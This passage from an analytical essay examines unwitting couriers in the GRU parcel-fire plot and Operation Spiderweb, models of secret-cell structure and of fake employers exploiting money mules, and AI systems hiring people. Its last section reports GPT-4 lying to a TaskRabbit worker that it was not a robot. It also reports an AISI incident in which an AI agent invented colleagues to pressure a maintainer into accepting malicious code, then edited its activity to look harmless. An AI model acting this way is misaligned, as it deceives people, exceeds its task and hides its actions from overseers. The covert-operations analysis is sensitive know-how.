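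It also put several cutouts between Kovačs and whoever sent the parcel. Kovačs could name Baburov, who is in Russia, beyond the reach of Lithuanian police. Baburov can name the shipmate, who has had a stroke and reportedly can't speak, and Miroshnikov, who died of cancer in early 2025. Blaming a dead commander is also convenient for Baburov. His story leaves out that the cargo went through Riga twice. Investigators think it first entered Latvia by post from Narva, an Estonian town on the Russian border. Lithuanian prosecutors suspect a Narva businessman and his partner of helping to send it, according to ERR News' *Russia's GRU parcel bomb operation traced to Estonia*.

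### What the couriers may have guessed

On Kovačs's first trip, in June, nobody met him in Vilnius. He says he left the car unlocked, went away for a while and found the boot empty when he returned, so he never saw who took the parcel. In July Baburov asked him to take another delivery to the commander's relatives. A member of Kovačs's family told Re:Baltica that he was more suspicious this time and at first refused, but gave in because his son's godfather was asking.

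He had good reason to be suspicious, since the relatives had not appeared and now needed a second delivery. But someone in his position might have suspected smuggling without knowing that a parcel would start a fire. Police who searched his home found a pistol with its serial number filed off and what looked like a phone jammer. These finds cast doubt on his description of himself as a helpful friend, but they don't show what he knew about the parcels.

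Lithuania's State Security Department believes members of the network got separate assignments and may not have known about the whole operation, UA.News reports. This makes the prosecutors' job harder, because the more the organisers divided the work, the less evidence there will be of what any one courier knew.

The men who allegedly prepared the parcels can't plausibly have thought the contents were ordinary. But they may not have known whom they were working for, since they knew their contact only by a screen name on Telegram. Their denial that they knowingly served Russian intelligence could therefore be true even if they knew what the parcels would do.

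The organisers apparently checked on their couriers as well as keeping them ignorant. When Kovačs and his nephews handed over the second delivery at a roadside on 17 July, a young woman photographed their car. Re:Baltica thinks she was probably collecting proof for the handlers.

### The courier who got lost

The parcels were supposed to go out in late June. Chebanenko left them in a rented flat in Vilnius on 28 June for Šuranovas to collect and post. Šuranovas couldn't find the flat, which was in a newly built complex, according to LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU’s parcel bomb plot* (2025). The man behind "Jarik Deppa" called off the attempt and sent Chebanenko back to make the parcels safe.

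The cargo then went to Kaunas and Poland, and by some unknown route to Moldova. It returned to Riga on 12 July in the luggage compartment of a coach full of passengers. Šuranovas finally posted the parcels on 19 July, three weeks late, according to the prosecutors' statement in LRT's *Lithuania says it busted Russian-linked network that planned terror attacks in Europe* (2025). (Re:Baltica gives 20 July, but the Leipzig parcel was already burning at 5:45 that morning.)

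This mistake probably happened because the work was divided. Chebanenko knew where the flat was, but a different man had to find it. Ignorance of the cargo had little to do with the mistake. Investigators say that Šuranovas had earlier supplied incendiary devices to a teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius, so he was among the least innocent couriers in the chain.

A long chain is fragile even if everyone in it tries hard. Between the coach in Riga and the delivery companies' counters, the cargo changed hands at least six times. If each handover has a probability *p* of going to plan, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them do is

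*p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 90% and six handovers, that is only 53%. If a coordinator notices each failure and can arrange one more attempt with the same chance of success, the figure becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)²)ⁿ,

or 94%. Baburov made just such a repair in July. When Kovačs had a motorcycle accident and didn't answer his phone, Baburov turned to Katser, whose stepson went to the bus station instead. Some failures can't be repaired, of course, and a parcel that a customs officer opens is gone for good. But the sums do show why someone has to follow the cargo from end to end, and whoever called off the June attempt had to know at least that the parcels were dangerous to leave lying in a flat.

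The last couriers were the staff of DHL and DPD, who had no idea what they were handling. The GRU didn't need to supervise them, because their employers paid them, tracked the parcels and made sure they went to the address on the label. The organisers couldn't control the timetable, however. The Leipzig parcel caught fire on the ground because its flight was late, ERR News reports, although it is unclear whether they planned to start a fire in the air.

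### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, drones flew out from under the roofs of prefabricated houses on lorries parked near airbases in the Murmansk, Irkutsk, Ryazan and Ivanovo regions of Russia. According to Meduza's *Kyiv’s patsies* (2025), Ukraine claims to have damaged 41 aircraft, half of them beyond repair, while its allies estimate that 10 to 13 were destroyed and Moscow says none were.

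The drivers came from Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) reports, based on interviews with their families and colleagues, that Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov heard about the job at a truck stop. For two months their new boss, Artem Timofeev, paid them about 50,000 roubles ($600) a month to repair used lorries he had bought. Other drivers dealt with him only as a customer with an ordinary load to move, according to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026).

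Like the women who practised pranks before the killing of Kim Jong-nam, Ryumin and Pytikov did weeks of paid work in which nothing bad happened. According to The Insider, the drivers told investigators that an unknown person contacted them on the day of the attack and told them where to stop.

The operation nearly failed because Ryumin's and Pytikov's lorries broke down on the way. Ryumin rang Timofeev to ask for repair money, and Timofeev said he was in China. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, he had left for Kazakhstan at the end of May. Ryumin told his wife that the lorry was a wreck and that he didn't need this kind of work. An unwitting agent can quit over ordinary grievances, and Timofeev couldn't explain why this delivery mattered more than most.

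Pytikov's lorry was carrying drones meant to attack a fifth airbase, in the Amur region, but it caught fire on the highway. A video shows a man carrying something red into the smoking trailer before an explosion. A friend recognised him as Pytikov and wondered whether he had gone in with a fire extinguisher. If so, he died because he didn't know what the lorry was carrying.

### Three accounts of what the drivers knew

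President Zelensky has said that the drivers were unaware of the drones. LB.ua's *Операція Павутина* (2026) adds that, according to SBU sources, the people who took part had long been back in Ukraine. Even if the drivers had helped, Kyiv would have had reason to deny it to protect them. But it evidently got its own people out and left the drivers next to the launch sites, which suggests that the drivers did not know.

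Two Russian authorities disagree about the case against the drivers. The Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, alleges that they belonged to an organised group with Timofeev, his wife and a man it calls "Borisovsky". The Prosecutor General's Office refused to approve the indictment. It found no direct evidence against the drivers after an investigation that filled more than 90 volumes, and thought the circumstantial evidence too weak for a trial.

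Most of the independent evidence comes from people who want the drivers home. Ryumin's wife says he woke to a bang, saw the drones and phoned her in shock, and that she told him to call the police. A colleague who had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years said they were sealed and that no driver would start taking the walls apart. The drivers say they called the police and tried to shoot the drones down. In Irkutsk, a local Telegram channel reported that truckers at the rest stop had thrown stones at the drones.

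The refusal by the Prosecutor General's Office is the most persuasive of these, because the main suspect had fled and the Russian state had strong reason to want somebody to punish. But the refusal isn't a finding of innocence, and the Investigative Committee has appealed against it.

A Moscow court released the four surviving drivers on 16 September 2026, after more than 15 months in detention. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that they still can't go home to their families, use the internet or talk to one another, because the case remains open. A lawyer said prison had damaged their health.

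### How long the secrecy had to last

In both operations, arresting a courier led the police at most to the next person up the chain. The lorry drivers could describe Timofeev, but he had already gone. None of them is known to have looked inside the load, and Ryumin's only complaint was about the lorry. The drivers had been tricked into attacking their own country, and they turned against the operation as soon as the drones appeared. This made little difference because the drones were already in the air. The SBU needed the drivers to remain unaware only until the afternoon of 1 June, and Ukraine then openly claimed the attack.

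The GRU, if it was responsible, needed the secrecy to last much longer, because Russia wanted to deny any involvement. Dividing the work among couriers worked badly here, partly because the organisers kept using the same people. Police caught the teenager from the IKEA fire on his way to Latvia with devices that Šuranovas had allegedly given him, which connected that fire to the parcels. Journalists also connected "Jarik Deppa" to the IKEA fire and to one that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre. Using a new courier for each job would have left fewer links. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 such recruits in Europe, calls them "cheap and plentiful", but organisers presumably find it easier to trust a courier who has already done a job for them. Cryptocurrency payments may also have left a trail, though it is unclear from published accounts whether any led to an arrest.

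### The people who had to know

Flis and colleagues identify "Jarik Deppa" as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian who travelled on forged Ukrainian passports. The Kyiv Independent's *Russians with spy ties behind 2024 parcel explosions in Europe, Lithuania says* (2025) instead reports that Mikhailov is the false name of a Ukrainian. "Deppa" gave orders to Chebanenko and Barkov and took orders from "Warrior". European intelligence sources told the journalists that someone at GRU headquarters runs the "Warrior" account, but The New York Times' *The Ex-Taxi Driver at the Center of Russia’s Shadow War* attributes it to a man named Kolosovsky in Krasnodar, in southern Russia. Derkavets is unlikely to have known who "Warrior" was, given that professional investigators disagree.

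Mikhailov knew too much for a cover story to keep him loyal. Russia's domestic security service had wanted him since 2015 for smuggling weapons, explosives or radioactive materials, but stopped looking for him in 2022. Flis and colleagues think this is when Russian intelligence recruited him, probably in return for help with his legal trouble. In March 2025 his name reappeared on Russia's wanted list, possibly so that Moscow could demand his return if a Western country arrested him. Moscow could presumably also use the listing against him if he stopped cooperating. He is reportedly hiding in Azerbaijan, and Poland has asked for his extradition.

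In the Ukrainian case, Timofeev hired and paid the drivers and answered Ryumin's complaints about the lorry. Somebody also had to bring each load to a stop near its target at the right time. If the Russian account of Timofeev is right, he must have known a good deal, and he could have sold the plan to Moscow at any point in those two months. No published source explains why he didn't, whether because he believed in Ukraine's cause, was paid or was promised a way out.

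## How much members of a secret group should know: models and evidence

The couriers in the parcel fires knew little about one another, so an arrest led police at most to the next person in the chain. Resistance movements, spy networks and terrorist groups often get the same protection by dividing into *cells*, small teams whose members know one another but can't name anyone in other cells. One member may also know a contact higher up.

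This protection has a cost, because members can't easily punish a traitor if they don't know his name or address.

### What one arrest reveals

A group of 21 people might consist of a coordinator and five cells of four. Members of each cell know one another, and the cell's leader also knows the coordinator. The table shows how many others each person could name if arrested, both in this group and in one where all 21 people know one another.

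| Person arrested | Can name, in cells | Can name, if everyone knows everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 3 | 20 |
| Cell leader | 4 | 20 |
| Coordinator | 5 | 20 |

The fully connected group has 210 pairs of people who know each other (21 × 20 ÷ 2). The group divided into cells has 35, with six in each of the five cells plus the coordinator's links to the five leaders.

The damage can spread further if police catch the people the first captive names and those people talk too. An ordinary member can lead police to his cell leader, who can lead them to the coordinator, who knows the other four leaders. If every captive named everyone they knew and police caught them all, the cells would collapse as completely as the other group, only more slowly. The cells are safer only because some captives keep quiet and some of the people named by others get away.

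Suppose police have a 50% chance of turning each link into an arrest. They need at least four steps to get from an ordinary member of one cell to an ordinary member of another, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Cell-mates may also talk, which provides other routes and raises the chance to about 14%. In the fully connected group, the chance is almost 100%, because any of the other members can lead police to the second member.

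### Knowing enough to punish

In *How to Organize Crime* (2008), the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac explain why a criminal group might want its members to know about each other, even though it would be safest if nobody knew anybody. They treat information as a way of creating trust. If Ann knows Bob's real name, where he lives or something incriminating about him, she can punish him for cheating, which makes him more likely to cooperate. But if police catch Ann, she can lead them to Bob.

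They represent cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they deal with each other only once, both cheat. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, fear of later punishment can keep them honest, and harsher punishment works better. Because of what she knows, Ann can punish Bob more harshly than by just refusing to work with him.

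Some criminals insist on having this kind of information. A companion paper, Baccara and Bar-Isaac's *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008), gives the example of American gangs that make new members commit a murder in front of their peers. Similarly, Campana and Varese found in their phone intercepts that people who shared information about violence worked together more often. A journalist who reported on organised crime had to reveal his address and those of close relatives.

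A group can coordinate its work without any of this information. The Italian resistance in the Second World War used code names for planning, so members could take part without knowing who the others really were. Code names protect a group, but they also make it harder to find and punish someone who disappears with the money.

### Pairs or a single boss

The companion paper uses a simplified model with an even number of members and these assumptions:

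- Police first decide how closely to watch each member, within a fixed budget. The group then organises itself, knowing how closely police are watching each person.
- Each member has a chance α of being caught directly.
- When police catch someone, they have a chance γ of also catching each person he holds information about. Those people may in turn lead police to others.
- The group gains *t* for every member about whom at least one other person holds information, and loses *k* for every member whom police catch.

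Under the last assumption, one person who can punish Bob is as effective as ten, so telling a second person about him adds risk but no benefit.

If two members hold information about each other and about nobody else, each has a chance of being caught of

α + (1 − α)αγ.

The first term is the chance that police catch him directly. The second is the chance that they miss him, catch his partner and get to him through the partner. If α is 10% and γ is 50%, the total is 14.5%.

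The next table applies the model to a group of four, using illustrative numbers. In the third column, police watch everyone equally and have a 10% chance of catching each member directly. In the fourth, they have a 1% chance of catching one member (the boss, if the group has one) and a 13% chance of catching each of the others.

| Who holds information | Members someone can punish | Expected arrests, equal scrutiny | Expected arrests, uneven scrutiny |
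|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A boss, about the other three | 3 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Two separate pairs | 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A boss, about the other three, one of whom also holds information about the boss | 4 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Everyone, about everyone | 4 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

Letting everyone know everyone nearly doubles the expected arrests compared with two pairs, and in this model the group gets nothing in return.

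The main result is that either cells or a hierarchy can be best, depending on how police divide their attention. If the group doesn't need a hold over every member, a hierarchy is best. The boss is the member who is hardest to catch, and holds information about the others. Nobody holds information about the boss, so an arrest lower down exposes nobody else.

However, nobody can punish the boss either. To do so, someone would have to hold information about him, and that person's arrest could then lead to the boss and through him to everyone else. When all members are equally easy to catch, dividing them into pairs is safer, because each member can punish the other and an arrest exposes only one more person. When one member is much harder to catch, the best arrangement is often a mixture in which that member holds information about some of the others, as what Baccara and Bar-Isaac call an "information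 hub", and the rest form separate pairs.

### What police can do about it

Police who understand this can make it harder for members to trust one another. Suppose the benefit of being able to punish one more member is 5% of the harm an arrest does to the group. Under equal scrutiny, each member brought into a pair adds 0.045 expected arrests, so the group forms two pairs and can punish all four members. Under uneven scrutiny, giving the boss a hold over the other three adds few expected arrests, but giving someone a hold over the boss adds about 0.12, which outweighs the benefit. The group can then punish only three members, with no change in the police budget.

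If interrogators could succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, equal scrutiny would work better. Each link would then add 0.054 arrests, slightly more than it is worth, so the group would form no links. Baccara and Bar-Isaac likewise find that equal scrutiny is more likely to prevent trust when the law allows more effective interrogation, and that uneven scrutiny can be better when legal limits are tighter. They don't address the ethics of interrogation. They also find that harsher methods sometimes make a group split into more cells without reducing the number of people it can discipline.

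This would be hard to turn into a police strategy, because the authorities would have to leave one member almost unwatched and the group would have to know this. The model also assumes that police care only about preventing trust and gain nothing from the arrests themselves, whereas real police presumably also want to catch people.

It also isn't obvious who would set up such a group. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest imagining a well-meaning outsider who arranges the links, but a real person in that role would know every member. They mention the al-Qaeda strategist Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, who proposed that cell builders should come from another area or go on suicide missions as soon as they finish. The second proposal removes the person who knows the most, but the group also loses his skill at building cells.

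Fake companies like those in the reshipping scams resemble the hierarchy with a boss who is hard to catch. The operator holds copies of every mule's identity papers, while the mules know nothing true about the operator. A criminal who knew what he was joining would be more likely to ask for protection in return.

### What terrorist leaders wrote down

In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro found evidence of a similar trade-off in terrorists' own papers. He asks how terrorist groups control their members and whether doing so makes the groups easier for governments to catch. He uses historical cases, captured documents and agency theory, which studies how to get people to do what you want when you can't watch everything they do.

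The leaders Shapiro (2013) describes in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* seem to have needed a great deal of control. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, said they spent more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. From 2005 until at least 2010, leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. In Belfast in 1973, the Provisional IRA's Gerry Bradley made his subordinates report their planned operations daily so they didn't get in one another's way.

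Even people near the top had to account for their spending. In the 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander, Mohammed Atef, complained that the explosives expert Midhat Mursi had not handed in receipts for a trip he took with his family. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) describes a feud between the two men that seems to have lasted until American forces killed Atef in 2001. The paper calls Atef Abu Hafs al-Masri and Mursi Abu Khabab.

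These records and reports were dangerous to keep, because an intelligence agency could find any email, call or spreadsheet. Shapiro thinks leaders accept the danger partly because large operations need coordination, and partly because, like other criminals, they can't use the courts to discipline their members.

The fact that a group kept records doesn't prove that its members were disloyal. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, made some of its members report their travel expenses and never had a problem with corruption. Shapiro (2008) points out in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* that the members may have been honest, or the reports may have deterred them from stealing.

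Captured documents are also a biased source of evidence on whether terrorists keep records. The main American database contained more than a million documents in 2008. Groups that wrote everything down are bound to be overrepresented in it, and a group that wrote nothing down might not appear at all. The documents show that some successful groups had a lot of paperwork, but they can't show how common this was.

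### When members believe in the cause but disagree with the leaders

A cell member who would never steal can still do something the leaders don't want. Shapiro notes that people who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. In a 2005 letter, the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, or local people would "start fighting us in the streets". They ordered the recipient to meet them in person two days later. A meeting may have been the best way to get him to obey, but it could have exposed everyone who attended.

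Members may also disagree with an order even when they have the same information as the leaders. In 1999 Jemaah Islamiyah's leader told one of its regional commands to send fighters to the Indonesian island of Ambon, where Muslims and Christians were fighting. Members resisted for several months because they thought the conflict was between locals and migrants, and not really about religion.

In Shapiro's model, a leader knows which target would best serve the group's political aims, but the operative who will carry out the attack doesn't. This reverses the usual situation in agency theory, where the worker knows more than the boss. The leader can send a message to help the operative choose, but this makes the government more likely to discover them. Silence is safer, but the operative then has to guess and may do the cause more harm than good, even if he wants exactly what the leader wants.

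If the leader and the operative also disagree about targets, the operative has reason to doubt the leader's message. An operative who thinks the leader is too cautious may suspect him of exaggerating how much an attack would damage the group's reputation. The leader then takes the risk of communicating and may still be ignored.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac model information that makes a member behave, while Shapiro's leaders also need to tell members what good behaviour would be. A fake company avoids much of this second problem by giving its recruits simple tasks. A mule can forward a parcel to the address on its label without knowing why the parcel matters, whereas the man who ran a cell in Ramadi needed to understand the city's politics.

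The two accounts also differ over what happens when subordinates know a lot about their leaders. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the group always gains some trust when somebody can punish the leader. Shapiro says that such subordinates can threaten their leaders, openly or by implication, which makes it hard for leaders to discipline them.

David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders left some "heinous and counterproductive" acts unpunished because they needed to keep their members' support. He claimed that the leaders would otherwise have stopped the violence well before the 1994 ceasefire. Shapiro acknowledges that Ervine, who later became a politician, had an interest in presenting the leaders as peacemakers. But leaders who depend on armed men have an obvious reason to be careful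 about punishing them, and the owner of a fake company has no such worry about a mule who doesn't know the owner's identity.

Shapiro concluded in August 2013 that bureaucracy ultimately dooms terrorist groups, and that they would never be more than a "tolerable nuisance" if governments stayed vigilant. Less than a year later, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, by then calling itself the Islamic State, controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the administrative system the group built between 2006 and 2008 gave it an early advantage over other rebels when it moved into Syria. Its paperwork made it easier to investigate but also helped it grow, and it had less need to hide once it controlled territory.

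### Traffickers can't wait as long

How secretive a group can be depends partly on how often it has to act. Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit argued this in 2007, comparing a drug-trafficking network with the network of the 11 September hijackers. Terrorists may spend years preparing for one attack and can keep contact to a minimum. Traffickers make money only by moving goods, so they must communicate regularly and tend to give up some security for efficiency. Two networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the reasoning is plausible.

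Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, examine a Montreal group that police investigated for two years. Police seized 11 of its shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase of the investigation. The researchers reconstructed the network from transcripts of communications that police had intercepted.

In the Montreal case, members revealed their connections by contacting one another, so nobody had to talk under interrogation for the group to be exposed. The cell model leaves out this risk. Code names may not protect members whose phones the police are tapping, and dividing a group into cells helps only if members also have less need to communicate.

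Seizing shipments without arresting anyone could also undermine trust in a group like this. A trafficker who hears that a load has disappeared but the courier is free might reasonably suspect the courier of stealing it or working for the police. An innocent mule whose parcel goes missing would probably assume the post had lost it.

### A simple model of theft

In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, members stay honest because someone can punish them. A simple model with assumed numbers illustrates how a fake job can also keep a recruit honest, without giving the recruit any information about the hidden employer.

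A recruit is holding goods or money worth *V*. They expect to earn *w* this week and every week after that if they stay honest. Next week's wage is worth only a fraction *d* of this week's to them, because they are impatient or think the job might end. Their expected wages are therefore worth

*w* + *dw* + *d*²*w* + … = *w* / (1 − *d*).

If they steal, they gain *V* and lose the job. They also expect a penalty *L*, which is how bad the punishment would be multiplied by their estimate of the chance of receiving it. A recruit who cares only about money stays honest if

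*w* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *V* − *L*.

Let *V* be $5,000, *w* be $500 and *d* be 0.8. The expected wages are worth $2,500. If the recruit expects no penalty, stealing is worth $5,000, so they steal. If they expect a penalty of $3,000, stealing is worth only $2,000, so they stay honest.

An employer that can't impose a penalty could double the wage to $1,000 or trust the recruit with no more than $2,500 at a time. It could also try to make the job seem more permanent, since raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the same $500 wage worth $5,000.

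If recruits know they are working for a criminal gang, the gang must create *L* itself. It might threaten violence or collect the kind of personal information that Baccara and Bar-Isaac describe, which exposes the recruit if police catch whoever holds it. Dividing the gang into cells reduces *L* because fewer people know enough about the recruit to punish them.

In a fake company, *L* comes from the recruit's mistaken belief that the employer could sue or call the police. The wage only has to be believable, because *w* is what the recruit expects to earn. Ignorance weakens enforcement in a cell, because members are less able to punish a recruit they can't identify, but strengthens it in a fake company, because a mule who doesn't know who the employer is overestimates how much it can punish them.

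### How sure the recruit has to be

The recruit may have some doubts about the company and still stay honest. Let *q* be the recruit's estimate of the chance that the company is real, and suppose they think a fake company would neither pay them nor be able to punish them. They then stay honest if

*q* × *w* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *V* − *qL*, or *q* ≥ *V* / (*w* / (1 − *d*) + *L*).

With the same wage and a penalty of $3,000, the denominator is $5,500:

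| Value the recruit holds | How sure they must be that the company is real |
|---|---|
| $500 | 9% |
| $1,000 | 18% |
| $2,500 | 45% |
| $5,000 | 91% |
| $6,000 | They steal even if they are certain |

A recruit who thinks the company is probably fake will still forward a $500 parcel, but if the parcel holds $5,000, even a 10% doubt is enough to make them keep it. This gives organizers another reason to send small amounts, besides the fact that a large sum tempts even a mule who has no doubts.

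Recruits who suspect a fraud may also be too frightened or too honest to steal from it. They may instead stop replying or go to the police, and the hidden employer loses them either way.

### The useful life of a recruit

Suppose now that a recruit believes in the company completely until something makes them suspicious, after which they stop cooperating. If the chance of this is *s* each week, the chance that they still believe after *n* weeks is

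(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The average time before they become suspicious is 1/*s* weeks.

| Weekly chance of suspicion | Still believe after 4 weeks | Still believe after 12 weeks | Average time until suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 54% | 20 weeks |
| 10% | 66% | 28% | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 41% | 7% | 5 weeks |

If a recruit's chance of becoming suspicious is the same every week, recruits will last only so long, but the employer has no reason to drop one who still believes the cover story, because that recruit is no more likely to become suspicious next week than a new one. An employer who drops recruits on a schedule must therefore expect the chance to rise, most obviously because a payday is coming.

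Suppose the employer makes $1,000 each time a recruit delivers and loses $2,000 when a recruit turns against the scheme. With a 5% chance of suspicion, the expected profit for the week is

0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $850.

If the recruit expects to be paid after four weeks and isn't, the chance might jump to 60%. The expected result for the fifth week is then

0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $2,000 = −$800.

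The employer does better to drop the recruit just before payday, as the reshipping operators did after about 30 days.

It could instead pay the wages. If a payment of $500 for each delivery keeps the chance of suspicion at 5%, the expected weekly profit falls from $850 to $375, but the recruit lasts 20 weeks on average. A recruit whom the employer drops after four weeks lasts about 3.7 weeks on average, since some become suspicious sooner. If it costs *R* to find a new recruit, dropping them is more profitable when

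$850 − *R* / 3.7 > $375 − *R* / 20,

which is true as long as *R* is less than about $2,200.

Public warnings can make recruits suspicious sooner. With these numbers, a weekly chance of suspicion above one in three would make even a new recruit unprofitable. Warnings might also increase *R* by making people less likely to answer the advertisements. If *R* rose above $2,200 while suspicion stayed low, the employer would start paying its recruits and keep them longer.

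Recruiting a money mule or parcel forwarder through spam or job boards presumably costs much less than $2,200. The hosts of North Korean IT workers, who did get paid, were probably harder to replace.

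## AI systems as the hidden employer

Money mules, parcel forwarders and the couriers in the parcel fires often knew their handler only through messages. An AI system without a body could in principle send those messages and have people do physical work for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made an early version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He imagined an AI much more intelligent than people but confined to a computer with an internet connection. It could order goods and services from firms that never meet their customers. For any remaining physical work, it would need at least one person it could pay, blackmail or deceive.

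The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI is so good at planning that a few simple physical steps are enough.
2. It can communicate with people and has something to offer them, or can pretend to.
3. Somebody will carry out the steps without understanding them.
4. Nobody works out what is happening in time to stop it.

Fraud gangs have already shown that the third premise is realistic by getting thousands of people to forward stolen money and goods for companies that didn't exist. The first premise is the most speculative, and much depends on it. One deceived person is enough if the physical part of a plan is a single errand, but an AI that needed dozens of skilled helpers would have the same trouble with them as any other secret organisation.

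Yudkowsky (2006) began a draft of the chapter by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. That is a reason to doubt confident claims about whether such a plan would work or fail.

### The worker who asked about robots

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can take actions such as browsing websites and sending messages with little supervision. In 2023 a research group called ARC Evals published tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could act as one. In the best-known test, GPT-4 hired someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with an online service. The service required new users to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out automated programs.

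ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how the testers and the model divided the work:

| Part of the job | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The idea of hiring a person, and the errand | Testers |
| A TaskRabbit account, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 | Testers |
| The job description, the $20 offer and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| Typing and clicking in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
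| The idea of going back to the worker for more help | A researcher's hint |
| The excuse when the worker became curious | GPT-4 |

The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether they were dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker kept helping and received a five-star review and a 10% tip, but by then the puzzle had expired and the task failed.

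Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie about being a robot, so the test shows that it would deceive a worker to get a job done. But the testers helped it so much that the test is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have run an operation. Vice reports that the testers found it "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources.

### Invented colleagues

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed a much more serious attempt to deceive someone. According to its *Incident Report*, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Instead, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

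The AI agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have become an unwitting agent, like the DHL and DPD staff who accepted the parcels that caught fire. The AI agent would not have needed to pay the maintainer or rely on their loyalty. However, checking code for problems is part of a maintainer's ordinary work, so a maintainer who did it well was an obstacle to the plan.

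AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These figures don't estimate how often AI agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but AISI saw the behaviour in correctly configured runs too.

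According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain to what extent the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. This matters for judging the model's intentions, but the maintainer would have been deceived either way. AISI also writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

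### What AI agents have hired people to do

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. Its founders are Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Semafor lists offers of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. It also mentions an AI agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

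Some customers seem to have wanted publicity more than work. The Decoder reported that one offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place holding a sign that said an AI had paid them to hold it. It thought the whole site was probably a joke. Anyone who took that job would have known about the AI's supposed role.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, and the other 204 came through the ordinary website. The site's data labelled 300 of the posters as human, including those behind all 99 software-posted jobs, so a worker had no reliable way to tell whether a person or software was hiring.

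A person can write a program that posts jobs, so automated posting doesn't prove that an AI agent made the decisions. One account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests automation but doesn't show who wanted the work done.

Several jobs resembled existing frauds. Eight involved creating accounts, in one case for $150 per verified account on a financial platform. Four involved standing in for another person professionally, including in job interviews, as the American hosts of North Korean IT workers sometimes did. In seven more jobs, an automated system asked workers to phone an organisation and report what they learned. A worker could make such a call without knowing its purpose, though that purpose might be innocent.

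The 303 jobs had places for 12,049 workers, but only 295 places, about 2.4%, were filled. A different table in the same preprint implies less than 1%. Semafor's count of more than 11,000 job ads is probably a count of these places. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a job required, but was never accepted or paid. Reshipping gangs also left workers unpaid, but on a new website the customer may simply have lost interest.

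In a widely publicised case from March 2026, an AI agent chose a man in Mexico from dozens of applicants to release a captive lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* reports that people supervised the whole process, and that the man said he had not been paid for two days' work, although the system showed a payment.

AI systems also hire people for conventional jobs. Andon Labs, a company that experiments with AI-run businesses, gave an AI agent called Luna a shop to run in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and that another of the company's AI agents advertised for a café barista, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. Andon Labs is the shop workers' legal employer and guarantees their wages. Unlike Your Mule Cashout's recruits, they could sue a real company if Luna cheated them.

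None of these cases is good evidence that an AI agent hired people for a purpose of its own. Most show that people will take instructions from software, and in some the software's involvement was the main attraction.

### Handler or employer

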